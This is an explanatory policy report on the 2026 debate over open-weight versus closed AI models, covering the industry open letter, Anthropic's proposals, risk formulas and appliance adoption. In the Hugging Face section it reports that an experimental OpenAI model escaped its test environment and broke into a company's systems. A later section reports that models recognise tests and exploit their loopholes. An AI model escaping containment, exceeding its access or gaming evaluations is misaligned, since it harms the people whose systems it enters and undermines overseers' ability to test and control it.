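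Nvidia would profit if companies took the paper's advice. It sells graphics cards and robot computers that can run small models, and the paper uses Nvidia's own models and software among its examples, though it says that the views are the authors' own. A small model needs less computing per task, but people would probably use AI more if it were cheaper. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, similarly says that open weights could increase AI use worldwide and so chip sales. In its annual report, quoted in Constellation Research's *Nvidia Nemotron*, Nvidia warns investors that US limits on supporting applications built on Chinese open models would "negatively impact our business".

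### Gatekeepers and outside scrutiny

The letter's argument about power is that if a few companies hold all the capable models, every other business depends on their prices and rules, and a failure at one of those companies affects everyone who relies on it. With open weights, more companies can offer models, build applications on them and rent out the servers that run them.

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) quotes a post by David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House. Sacks called the leading closed labs "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue" and accused them of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors.

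OpenAI cut off the maker of the Kumma teddy bear for a reason that most parents would support. Supporters of open release worry that a developer could use the same power to cut off access for a worse reason, such as holding back a rival. A later section covers whether open weights reduce that power or hand it to other companies.

The letter's safety argument is based on an analogy with open-source software, where outsiders find and fix flaws because they can read the code. Researchers who have a model's weights can run any test they like on a version that does not change, and they can examine its internal calculations. With a hosted model, they see only what the developer's system returns. The letter warns that closed models can therefore fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

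Openness helps outsiders find problems in a model more than it helps them fix those problems. This differs from software, where a programmer who finds a bug can usually point to the faulty line and propose a correction. A weights file has no readable lines, so a researcher who discovers a dangerous behavior may not know which numbers cause it.

### How Hugging Face investigated its own breach

The letter also argues that people who defend computer systems need models as capable as those attackers use. Supporters could cite a recent incident at Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, as an example.

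In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset exploited flaws in the software that processes uploads and ran the attacker's code on a company machine. The agent then collected login credentials and spread to several internal groups of computers over a weekend. It left a log of more than 17,000 events.

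Hugging Face's security team first tried to use hosted frontier models to work out what the agent had done, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the attack log was full of real attack commands. The safeguards couldn't distinguish a victim studying an attack from a criminal preparing one. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and it didn't require sending the attack data or the credentials in the log outside the company.

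The attacker was a closed, experimental OpenAI model. According to OpenMined, it had escaped from its testing environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, even though OpenAI had not published its weights.

This incident is good evidence that a hosted service can refuse a legitimate defender during an attack, but weaker evidence for open release in general. Hugging Face writes that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advises other companies to have a capable model tested and ready before an attack. Developers of hosted models could also make exceptions for victims who prove who they are, and OpenMined is working on technology for this. Attackers also benefit from models that don't refuse their requests, so one incident can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more. Hugging Face also has a stake in the debate, as a host of open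 models and one of the letter's first signatories.

### What prompted the letter

On the day Hugging Face published its account, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights. In blind tests, developers preferred it to every leading American model for coding the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Even at four bits per weight, K3 would take up 1.4 TB, far more memory than any household product has. It is relevant to appliances indirectly, because developers could use its outputs to train smaller models.

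Four days later, Axios reported that the Trump administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. Officials had already considered several ways to discourage their use. One was to put Chinese labs on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access without a license. Another was to issue an order letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues who feared stifling innovation had stopped all these efforts, but some of those colleagues had since left the government.

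Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that by July 24 the White House was supporting open weights while accusing Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for Chinese companies that stole technology in this way.

The letter appeared that day, before K3's weights were available. It does not mention China or Moonshot. Moonshot published the weights on July 27, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026).

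The letter asks policymakers to expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, and to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods. It also asks them to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, but does not specify when a restriction would no longer be premature. It calls for the law to target unlawful copying from closed models rather than distillation itself.

It also acknowledges that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. Yet it calls for protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms". Those two statements are hard to reconcile, because if regulators wait until an open-weight model has caused serious harm, people will already have copies that nobody can recall.

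In early August, Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the government's new framework for reviewing frontier models places no restrictions on open models after release. Hess's *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026) reported that American open-weight models were exempt from the review. By mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

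### Who signed and what they stand to gain

The version released on the first day, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signatories, including Meta, IBM, Mistral, Mozilla and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The marketing news site PPC Land counted 77 for the same day, but that date is probably wrong, since its list includes Google and OpenAI, which Axios says joined over the following weekend. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) put the number at 235 on August 2, and Microsoft reported more than 270 a day later. Microsoft has since stopped adding names.

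*Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (James, 2026) reports that none of the signatories sold access to a closed frontier model when the letter launched. Many were in businesses that benefit when other people's models are cheap and plentiful. Chipmakers, server vendors and cloud companies can earn money whenever someone runs a model, whoever trained it. Software companies save on fees, and venture funds own shares in start-ups that do the same. PrismML, which signed later, has an especially direct interest because its Bonsai 27B is a compressed version of a Chinese open-weight model.

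Google and OpenAI sell closed models, so their signatures look more like a concession. But the letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing anything, so signatories gave up little.

Most of the companies that would put these models into toys and kitchen appliances did not sign the letter. Apple, Samsung, LG and Mattel, for example, are not on the final list of signatories. Their absence may mean little, since the letter was about American policy.

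The signatories' commercial interests are a reason to check their claims, but people with different interests also support some of those claims. The House committee agrees that price and adaptability attract businesses to open models. OpenMined notes that a 2024 US government review recommended not restricting open weights but keeping the option to do so later. Anthropic, the only frontier lab that declined to sign, says that it has never sought a ban and agrees that open weights widen access and give customers more control. It disputes the safety claims, for which the letter gives no data.

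## The case for keeping control of the most capable models

Anthropic and the companies that signed the July letter agree that nobody can recall a published model. Anthropic and others who want developers to keep control of the most capable models give that fact much more weight than those companies do. If a developer keeps a harmless model closed, it can publish the model later and the public loses only the benefits of the months in between, but it can't take back a dangerous model after publishing it.

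Some flaws are discovered only after release, as when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o too flattering. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) adds that tests before release cover only the developer's original file. Other people then fine-tune that file, merge it with other models or connect it to tools, and the result can fail tests that the original passed. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing.

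A developer that keeps control of a model at first can still publish its weights later. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) recounts that OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing it. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service and published the weights only eleven days later, which left little time for problems to surface.

### Putting numbers on the argument

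Suppose a model has passed its tests. Let p be the probability that it still has a serious flaw, H the cost of the harm that flaw would cause, and r the fraction of that cost the developer could avoid by withdrawing the model. Then:

expected loss from giving up withdrawal = p × H × r

The remaining harm, p × H × (1 − r), happens whether the model is open or hosted, so it doesn't affect the choice. If B is the extra benefit of publishing the model instead of hosting it, publishing is better when B is larger than p × H × r.

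All the figures in this table are invented.

| Case | p | H | r | p × H × r | B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very capable model | 2% | $10 billion | 0.5 | $100 million | $75 million | Keep closed |
| Same model, flaw less likely | 0.5% | $10 billion | 0.5 | $25 million | $75 million | Publish |
| Small appliance model | 2% | $20 million | 0.5 | $0.2 million | $75 million | Publish |
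| Very capable model, withdrawal too late | 2% | $10 billion | 0.01 | $2 million | $75 million | Publish |

The argument for control fails when p or H is small, or when withdrawing the model would prevent almost none of the harm. If the developer can get p below 1.5 percent, it should publish.

The developer can also keep the model closed for a year and publish it if no serious flaw has appeared. Suppose the $75 million in benefits would arrive evenly over five years, and a year of hosted use would reveal 60 percent of serious flaws. Waiting a year costs $15 million in benefits and leaves $60 million. If no flaw has appeared by then, p has fallen to about 0.8 percent, and giving up the ability to withdraw the model costs about $40 million. On these numbers, waiting a year is the best policy, because publishing then is worth roughly $20 million more than keeping the model closed for good,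 whereas publishing on the first day is worth $25 million less.

The formula is less helpful for catastrophes. If H is $1 trillion and the other numbers stay the same, publishing is wrong whenever p exceeds about 1 in 6,700. No test can tell whether p is 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 10,000. The decision then depends mostly on whether the burden of proof falls on the developer who wants to publish or the critic who wants to stop it.

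The formula also includes only the value of being able to withdraw the model. It leaves out that publishing can increase H, because anyone can remove the safeguards, and that hosting has its own dangers, such as a failure that affects every customer at once.

### When closed weights don't help

The value of r depends on how quickly the harm happens. Closed weights didn't stop OpenAI's experimental model from breaking into Hugging Face. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI later paused parts of its training for two weeks and added controls. Those steps could prevent another attack but couldn't undo the first one.

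A developer also can't withdraw a model that someone has stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of a closed model's weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centers may be unable to stop the best-equipped attackers. The programmer antirez, replying to Anthropic in July, argued that leaks are the greater danger. He said one insider could copy a few terabytes, and the result would be the same as if the company had published the model, except that nobody would have prepared for it. He expects the first serious AI accident to happen inside a frontier lab.

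Some people who worry about AI think open weights are the wrong target. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that the urgent danger is AI that improves itself inside the leading labs, which are far ahead of open-weight developers. The author, who works for a company that serves open models, wants governments to stop frontier development altogether. This argument supports more control over closed developers, but it doesn't show that publishing their models would be safe.

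### What Anthropic proposed

In a statement Anthropic published on July 27, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the world's most powerful models and use them for military superiority or repression. That danger is the same whether or not it publishes the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one it trains in secret. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will behave in ways their developers didn't intend. He thinks open weights may carry more of this second kind of risk, because their use is hard to monitor and nobody can withdraw them. But he argues that barring American companies from using Chinese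 models would not help, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Amodei proposed three measures instead of a ban. The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and act against smuggling. It should also deter large-scale distillation, which he says lets Chinese labs come within a few months of the American frontier with fewer chips. Finally, every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

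The first two measures would affect open release indirectly, by making it harder for Chinese labs to train strong models. They can't stop a lab from publishing a model it has already trained, as Commey notes about chip controls.

Amodei had described the testing in more detail in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. It proposes that a qualified outside tester examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tester would look at four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that failed, under a system based on aviation safety.

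In practice, such a rule would be stricter for open models than for hosted ones, even if the wording were the same for both. A regulator that mistakenly approved a hosted model could reverse the release, but it couldn't reverse an open one, so it would have good reason to demand a wider margin of safety before approving an open model.

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on Astral Codex Ten, AI risk blogger Scott Alexander calls Anthropic's position ambiguous. He writes that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and that Anthropic praises only those without dangerous abilities. In September, Anthropic argued that GLM-5.3, a newer open-weight model from Z.ai, posed a major cyberattack risk, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Anthropic's testing rule could keep the strongest open-weight models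 from being published, although the company is not asking for a ban on the whole category.

The newsletter writer thezvi, who supports regulation, argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that a law can't deal with catastrophic risks if it lets anyone publish any model as long as it is open.

### Can testers and closed developers be trusted?

Testing before release has become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often recognize when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed. Amodei also warns, in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, that harmful behavior can develop during training without showing up in tests.

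Unreliable tests are a problem for Anthropic's proposal, but they strengthen the argument from irreversibility. If passing a test is only weak evidence that a model is safe, the probability p that it proves harmful stays high after the test, and the ability to withdraw the model is worth more.

Testers can also fail a safe model. A large company can afford to fix the problem and apply again, but a small one may run out of money. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information they need, and wants safeguards against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. antirez thinks no company should be the only judge of its own model and calls for an international safety organization that governments recognize.

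Critics also point out that Anthropic sells closed models. David Sacks, the White House adviser, accuses it of "regulatory capture", or using regulation to shut out competitors. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, a comment by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls the company's position defensible in principle but notes that it suits a well-funded developer. Amodei replied, as Kahn reports, that Anthropic tries to favor rules that slow frontier companies down while helping smaller ones. Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training.

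Commey explains why neither closed nor open developers are good judges of the public interest. A closed model earns its developer subscription revenue whether or not the secrecy makes anyone safer, and publishing a model can win users and weaken a rival while others bear the harm from misuse. This conflict of interest matters most for the estimates of p and H, which a closed developer makes from evidence that outsiders can't check, and that is a good reason to have someone else do the testing. The conflict doesn't refute the argument about irreversibility, since the formula is the same whoever uses it.

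### Why attack may outrun defense in biology

The July letter assumes that broad access to capable models helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and biology is his main example.

Very few people today have both the ability and the desire to cause a pandemic. The skills take years to learn, and people who learn them usually have careers and a lot to lose. Amodei fears that a capable model could guide an untrained person through the work over weeks or months, much as technical support helps someone fix a computer. Many more people would then be able to cause a pandemic, including some who want to.

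Once an attack began, the defenders would be slower than the virus, which spreads by itself. A government has to detect it, develop a vaccine or treatment, and get that to millions of people. Anthropic's statement says this takes years even in the best case, and cites Operation Warp Speed, the American program to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. AI could shorten the research, but people would still have to manufacture and deliver the vaccine. Amodei is more hopeful about cyberattacks, because they are less likely to kill people and he thinks that with enough investment, defense could keep up.

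This argument implies a very high H but not necessarily a high r. Withdrawing a model after someone has released a virus would do little to stop the virus. Control is useful mainly before the attack, when the developer can refuse requests, notice a suspicious customer and close the account. Anthropic runs a separate filter that blocks answers related to biological weapons, which accounts for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some models. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave such a filter out. The biology argument therefore supports monitoring and filtering more than it supports recall.

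Some of the evidence that models help attackers comes from Anthropic. Amodei writes that the company's measurements in mid-2025 suggested models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. He also responds to skeptics who would rather block attackers at other points, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. He supports such screening alongside safeguards on models, but notes that the United States doesn't require it.

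The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that people who want to kill at random may lack the patience for months of laboratory work, or may not want a weapon that could infect them. He replies that it would take only one exception.

Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, expects a warning before the worst case. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks listed on Wikipedia is zero. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and that governments will act after the first deaths. He acknowledges that attacks are rare and AI is improving quickly, so there may be no attempt in between to give that warning.

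A ban at that point would cover only new releases, so Alexander's plan works if the models people already have are too weak for a much worse attack. The plan fails if a single release is much more capable than earlier ones.

### Who has to wait when a model is withheld

Keeping a model closed delays only the people who can't get a similar one elsewhere. Commey modeled this objection mathematically, assuming that each group has a constant chance per year of finding an adequate substitute, by stealing weights, distilling a hosted model or downloading another developer's release. If that rate is λ, the probability that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt).

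In Commey's illustrative baseline, the rate λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. The attackers wait an average of about 1.05 years for a substitute, and the defenders about 1.43. After two years, the chance of still lacking one is 15 percent for the attackers and 25 percent for the defenders. If those rates were right, withholding the model would hold back the defenders longer than the attackers. But the rates are assumptions, and nobody has measured the real ones.

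Commey treats opportunists as a separate group that has few ways to get a withheld model but would gain almost all of the model's power from a public release. They resemble the untrained attackers in Amodei's biology argument, so withholding a model is most useful against the people Amodei worries about most. This benefit lasts only until another developer publishes a similar model, so Anthropic's statement says that testing would have to be global and include China. Amodei thinks this is possible for biological weapons because China would also be at risk.

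Before it released gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI faced the question of whether similar models were already available. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot performed about as well on a test of practical biology knowledge, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Keeping gpt-oss closed would therefore have withheld little of the knowledge this test measures. But if every developer reasons this way, many small increases in risk can add up to a large one, as Bengio and colleagues warn.

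Commey also compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards was best in 44 percent of them, and giving selected defenders early access before publishing was best in 31 percent. Permanent control was best in 18 percent, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7 percent. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose for the assumptions, so they are not the odds that each policy is best. With wider ranges, permanent control was best in 32 percent. Permanent control did best where opportunists would do a lot of damage and sophisticated attackers would take a long time to find substitutes.

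### A proposal for three tiers

Some proposals would set different rules for different models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends that developers release open-weight models when they can do so safely and delay release otherwise. Toh and Jain's more detailed proposal, from the fall of 2026, divides AI systems into three tiers.

The first tier is for learning. Its models have deliberately limited abilities, and anyone can download them anonymously. The second is for research and business. Its weaker models could have open weights, while stronger ones might require registration, identity checks and monitoring. The third contains models at or near the frontier. Their weights would never be public, and only approved organizations could use them, with a record of who did what.

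Four criteria determine a system's tier: its capability, how independently it acts, how serious the consequences could be in its field, and its intended use and safety record. The system goes into the highest tier that any one of them indicates. A model for schools that turned out to be good at designing viruses would move to a higher tier, whatever its developer called it. Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to apply the criteria.

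The safety criterion could close more models than the three tiers suggest. If people have shown they can remove a system's safeguards, the system gets the narrowest access its tier allows or moves up a tier until its developer provides better evidence. Toh and Jain stress how cheaply people can remove safeguards from open weights, so a strict reading of their rule would leave few second-tier models open.

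Supporters of a tiered approach acknowledge that restricting frontier models concentrates power, that weights leak, and that some developers will publish theirs anyway. They expect the tiers to make the spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive, but not to end it.

### Where household models would fall

Most people who hold this position would let developers keep publishing the models that fit in today's appliances. Anthropic would exempt less capable models from testing, and Toh and Jain want first-tier models to be as open as possible. Bengio and colleagues write that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk when a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. The models in dispute, such as Kimi K3, are mostly far too large to run on kitchen appliances.

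Toh and Jain's criterion for independence is harder to apply to appliances. It moves a system toward the top tier if the system acts for long periods with authority over things outside itself. A small model that runs a family's heating and door locks for weeks might meet that description, even though it is far less capable than frontier models. A toy maker could use the same model to tell bedtime stories. A regulator would have to judge each product separately, because each product's maker decides how much authority to give the model.

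Amodei's threshold has the opposite problem. It depends on the amount of computing used in training, but distillation can give a small model some of a larger model's abilities with much less computing. A model could stay under the threshold, fit on a household device and still have an ability the test was meant to find.

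## Does open release bring AI into products sooner?

China has had the largest test so far of whether downloadable models bring AI into products sooner. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. Within six weeks, many of the country's big appliance brands and more than a dozen carmakers had announced that they were using DeepSeek's models.

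*开源大模型DeepSeek 实现三个“首次”* (2025), a Chinese policy brief, attributes R1's quick spread through industry to its openness. That is plausible, but nearly all the products using R1 must have sent people's questions to a server, where a closed model could have answered them too.

### The announcements of February 2025

Carmakers moved first. On February 6, Geely said it would distill R1 into two models of its own, according to SMM, a Chinese market news service. One would operate the vehicle's controls, and the other would run in the car and start interactions with the driver. The next day Voyah, a Dongfeng brand, promised some of its owners DeepSeek through an over-the-air update from February 14, TechNode (2025) reported. Zeekr, owned by Geely, had put R1 into its voice assistant and planned to release it soon. BYD announced that it would combine DeepSeek with its vehicle software, according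 to the South China Morning Post. By February 17, Li (2025) had counted more than a dozen major carmakers in *Carmakers signing up to use DeepSeek AI*.

Television makers followed within days. TMTPost's *Hisense Integrates DeepSeek, Launches Industry’s First Deep Thinking Smart TV* (2025) reported on February 12 that Hisense was updating its sets so viewers could switch between R1 and V3, another DeepSeek model. By February 27, Haier, Hisense, TCL, Midea, Skyworth, Changhong and the kitchen brand Robam had connected to DeepSeek, according to Xinhuanet (2025). Fan (2025) wrote in China Daily that Gree planned to build a model for its industry on top of DeepSeek's. Tuya, which provides software and a cloud service to many smaller device brands, also announced support for DeepSeek.

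Some companies announced that they were connecting their products to DeepSeek before they could explain what the connection was for. Yicai (2025) asked TV makers how DeepSeek would improve their sets, received no answer in time, and asked DeepSeek's chatbot instead. *China's DeepSeek frenzy enters the home* (Yu and Goh, 2025) includes an independent analyst's example of what might be possible, a household robot that could gently wax a bedroom floor while avoiding the Legos. No company was selling such a robot.

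### What owners received

Hisense's televisions are the clearest case of a finished product. On March 14, 53 days after R1's release, the company told investors that it had upgraded every set equipped with its AI agents to support DeepSeek, according to Gelonghui's *所有搭載智能體的海信電視都已完成升級並全面支持DeepSeek*. Owners could start a conversation with DeepSeek by pressing a button on the remote control or by speaking. Hisense did not say how many TVs it had updated or how many viewers used the feature.

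What changed in the group's refrigerators and air conditioners is less clear. Hisense Home Appliances' *2024 年年度报告* (2025) describes a deep integration of DeepSeek with the company's own Xinghai model, but not in enough detail to show which appliances changed.

Changhong's televisions offered what was essentially a chatbot on a large screen. The viewer opened the company's assistant by voice, selected DeepSeek's "deep thinking" option and asked a question aloud. Hisense went somewhat further, combining DeepSeek with its own model to recommend films based on family members' ages and viewing history. Xinhuanet noted that some companies had only connected their products to an outside service.

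The full R1 could not have run inside any of these appliances. It has 671 billion weights, which would take up about 94 GB even at the 1.125 bits per weight that PrismML used for its phone model.

DeepSeek also published smaller models distilled from R1, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights. At four bits per weight, the smallest needs about 0.75 GB, which some televisions could spare. In an article by 德才 (2025) for Deutsche Welle, the AI researcher Dean Ball predicted that such models would spread quickly because they run on local hardware. But of the companies above, only Geely described running a model derived from R1 inside its product, and this was still a plan.

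### Would a closed model have taken longer?

A company whose product already sends requests to a server can switch to a new model quickly, whether or not the weights are public. OpenAI released GPT-5.1, a closed model, on November 12, 2025, and FoloToy was offering it in its teddy bears before the end of the month. That took at most 18 days, compared with 25 days for Voyah's planned update with R1, an open model. Two cases can't establish a general rule, but they show that closed weights don't have to cause a long delay.

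Chinese companies could also choose closed models. S&P Global's *SAIC Volkswagen integrates DeepSeek AI model into smart cockpit* describes an SUV, introduced on February 17, that paired DeepSeek with Baidu's ERNIE Bot. Baidu had not yet published the weights of the models behind ERNIE Bot, but they reached drivers in the same car and at the same time as DeepSeek.

Many appliance makers also had AI before R1. Hisense (2025) showed AI-enabled home appliances at a trade show in Las Vegas on January 8, and Xinhuanet names several models that Chinese appliance makers had developed themselves. For these companies, R1 improved an assistant they already had.

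Publicity also played a part. An official of the China Video Industry Association told Yicai that "given the current market buzz", all the leading appliance makers were likely to connect to DeepSeek. Yu and Goh describe national pride in a Chinese company that had matched Western systems at a much lower cost. OpenAI does not offer its models in China, so manufacturers there could not pick the best-known American alternative. A closed Chinese model that was just as cheap and famous might have spread almost as fast.

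Openness probably helped. Any cloud company could host R1, so an appliance maker did not have to rely on DeepSeek's servers during a surge in demand. DeepSeek's license also let Geely train its models on R1's outputs, which developers of closed models usually forbid when the result would compete with them. Nobody has measured how much time either advantage saved.

### Lower prices and weaker demand

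Open models can be cheaper even when they run on a server. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied OpenRouter, a service that passes companies' requests to many hosted models and handles just under 1 percent of the market. In the summer of 2025, open models on OpenRouter cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens, while closed models cost $1.86. Several companies can host the same open model, as many as 19 in one case, and competition between them pushes the price toward the cost of running it. All five providers of Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model, charged the same price.

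That gap could matter to an appliance maker. Suppose a family asks its refrigerator 20 questions a day and each one uses 1,200 tokens, including the instructions that the maker's software adds. The refrigerator would use about 8.8 million tokens a year, which would cost $16 at the average price for closed models and $2 at the average for open ones. Over ten years, the maker would pay about $163 for a closed model or $20 for an open one. A company can absorb the difference in a luxury refrigerator, but the maker of a cheap appliance could leave out the assistant because of it.

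Price influenced OpenRouter's customers less than one might expect. Closed models accounted for about 80 percent of the tokens and 96 percent of the revenue. Open models reached about 90 percent of the closed models' benchmark performance, and usually caught up with the best closed ones within three to six months. Alibaba's Qwen 235B scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on a science test and a coding test at about a tenth of the price, but customers used GPT-4.1 far more.

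Nagle and Yue then estimated how much less customers used an open model than a closed one with the same price and test scores. In simplified form, their equation is:

log(tokens) = a + b × log(price) + c × test scores + d × open

Because the equation uses logarithms and "open" is one unit higher for an open model than for a closed one, an open model's use is e^d times that of a comparable closed model. The estimates of d ran from about −1.0 to −2.1, which puts e^d between about 0.37 and 0.12. Customers therefore used open models about 63 to 88 percent less than comparable closed ones. Nagle and Yue stress that this is a correlation. The result lost statistical significance when they let the effect of openness vary with test scores.

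The study lists several possible reasons. Customers may care about reliability or legal accountability, which benchmarks don't measure. A toymaker, for example, might reasonably pay more for a supplier it can hold responsible. A company that has spent months adapting its instructions to one model has to redo some of that work to switch to another. Other companies may not have heard of the newer models, or may wrongly believe that using an open model exposes their data to competitors. The study can't show how much each reason matters.

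Nagle and Yue also calculated what would happen if open models disappeared and their users switched to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. Total spending on OpenRouter would rise by 1.0 to 3.5 percent. Because open models bring in only about 4 percent of the revenue, the people who use them would pay roughly 25 to 90 percent more. The calculation assumes that developers of closed models would not raise their prices once the competition was gone.

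The study leaves out fine-tuned models and models that people run on their own hardware, the two uses that matter most for on-device products. It is evidence that a low price alone doesn't win customers for hosted models, but it doesn't show whether downloadable weights bring AI into appliances sooner.

More recent data from OpenRouter show a much higher share for open models. Their share had stayed around 22 to 25 percent over 2025, apart from a brief rise to 35 percent, according to the investor Tunguz (2025). In one week in mid-2026, it was 69.1 percent, counting only tokens from models that the data identify by name (Tunguz 2026). Use jumped after each cluster of new releases and stayed at the higher level.

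The low share in 2025 therefore didn't reflect a lasting preference for closed models, at least among OpenRouter's customers. These customers can switch models easily, though, and Tunguz adds that open models still handle only a fraction of all AI use. Token counts are also a poor measure of how widely household products use AI, since a few busy coding agents can use more tokens in a day than the refrigerator in the example would use in a year.

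### What "Two Loops" counts

Luong (2026) makes the most ambitious argument that open release brings AI into products sooner. *Two Loops*, a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that China benefits from two processes that strengthen each other. In the first, developers download Chinese open models, adapt them and publish the results, which gives other developers more to build on. In the second, factories and robots that use AI produce data that companies can use to improve their models. Small specialized models connect the two processes, because a factory can fine-tune one cheaply and run it on modest hardware.

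Luong has good evidence that developers are adopting the models. The research group Epoch AI counted 337 Chinese open models in 2025, up from 32 in 2022, and 622 American ones, up from 213. The Chinese government claimed 1,509 in July 2025, but Luong warns that some counts include fine-tuned versions of other developers' models. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face in August 2025. By the end of the year, developers had published more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on the site.

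None of these figures measures how many products contain the models. A company can download a model once and install it in a million televisions, or download it again for every automated test. Luong's comparison of derivatives includes compressed copies and small add-ons, so hipfire's conversion of Bonsai would count even though it isn't a new product. Nobody outside OpenAI can publish an altered copy of GPT-4.1, so comparing derivatives will always make open models look more popular than closed ones.

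Luong also writes that 80 percent of American start-ups build on Chinese models. Luong took the figure from an article in The Economist, and it is a rough estimate by one partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that later signed the open letter in favor of open weights. The estimate may cover only start-ups that use open models. If it does, and a quarter of all start-ups use them, the share of all start-ups that build on Chinese models is 20 percent.

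The evidence about factories is weaker. Luong's main example is a plant in Guangdong, where AI that analyzes camera images reduced equipment repair rates by 20 percent and saves about $140,000 a year. The figures come from Huawei, which sells the type of network equipment the plant uses. Luong doesn't identify the model, so the example may have nothing to do with open release. A better example is InternVLA-M1, a robot-control model that Shanghai AI Lab built from an open Qwen language model with three billion weights, though people can't buy the robot system for their homes.

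The argument also depends on companies sharing what they learn. Luong says factory data are valuable because they are proprietary, which gives a company a reason to keep both the data and the improved model to itself. Some Chinese robot makers have published datasets, but Tang Jie, a cofounder of Z.ai, wrote in 2025 that China's high-quality data remained "fragmented and scattered".

Luong acknowledges that China's success with open models has not clearly given it a larger share of AI applications. In August 2025, 93 percent of visits to the websites of leading American and Chinese language models went to American ones, according to the research organization RAND. An appendix to the paper says it is premature to compare how widely open and closed models are used in applications, partly because companies can build similar products on either.

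### How closed models reach large numbers of devices

Apple, Google, Samsung and Amazon can put a model into people's homes without publishing it, because they already have products there and a way to update them. Apple said in January 2025 that people were using more than 2.35 billion of its devices. A month later, Amazon said there were more than 600 million Alexa devices. Many of these devices are too old or too weak to run the companies' newest on-device models, but they can still use a hosted model, as Samsung's older refrigerators do.

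A company that makes its own devices can still be slow to add AI to them. Amazon demonstrated a version of Alexa based on a large language model in September 2023 but didn't begin releasing it to customers until March 2025, 18 months later. Hisense brought R1 to its televisions in less than two months, though the comparison is unfair to Amazon because an assistant that controls lights and door locks has to be much more reliable than a chat window on a TV.

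Most smart-home companies preferred to run AI models on servers, because servers were easy to upgrade and let them add features quickly and charge for the service. TechInsights' *Edge AI chips Aren’t Coming to Smart Home Devices* (2025) expected on-device chips to make up barely 5 percent of the $7 billion market for smart-home AI, or about $350 million, and data center chips to make up the rest. This share of spending understates how many products have on-device AI, because a data center processor costs far more than the chip in a thermostat. Still, most of the industry was moving toward servers, and open weights help most when the model has to run inside the product.

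Open release should make the biggest difference to companies that want AI in their products but have no model of their own, such as small toymakers. Without an open model, they would often have to use one on a server or go without a language model.

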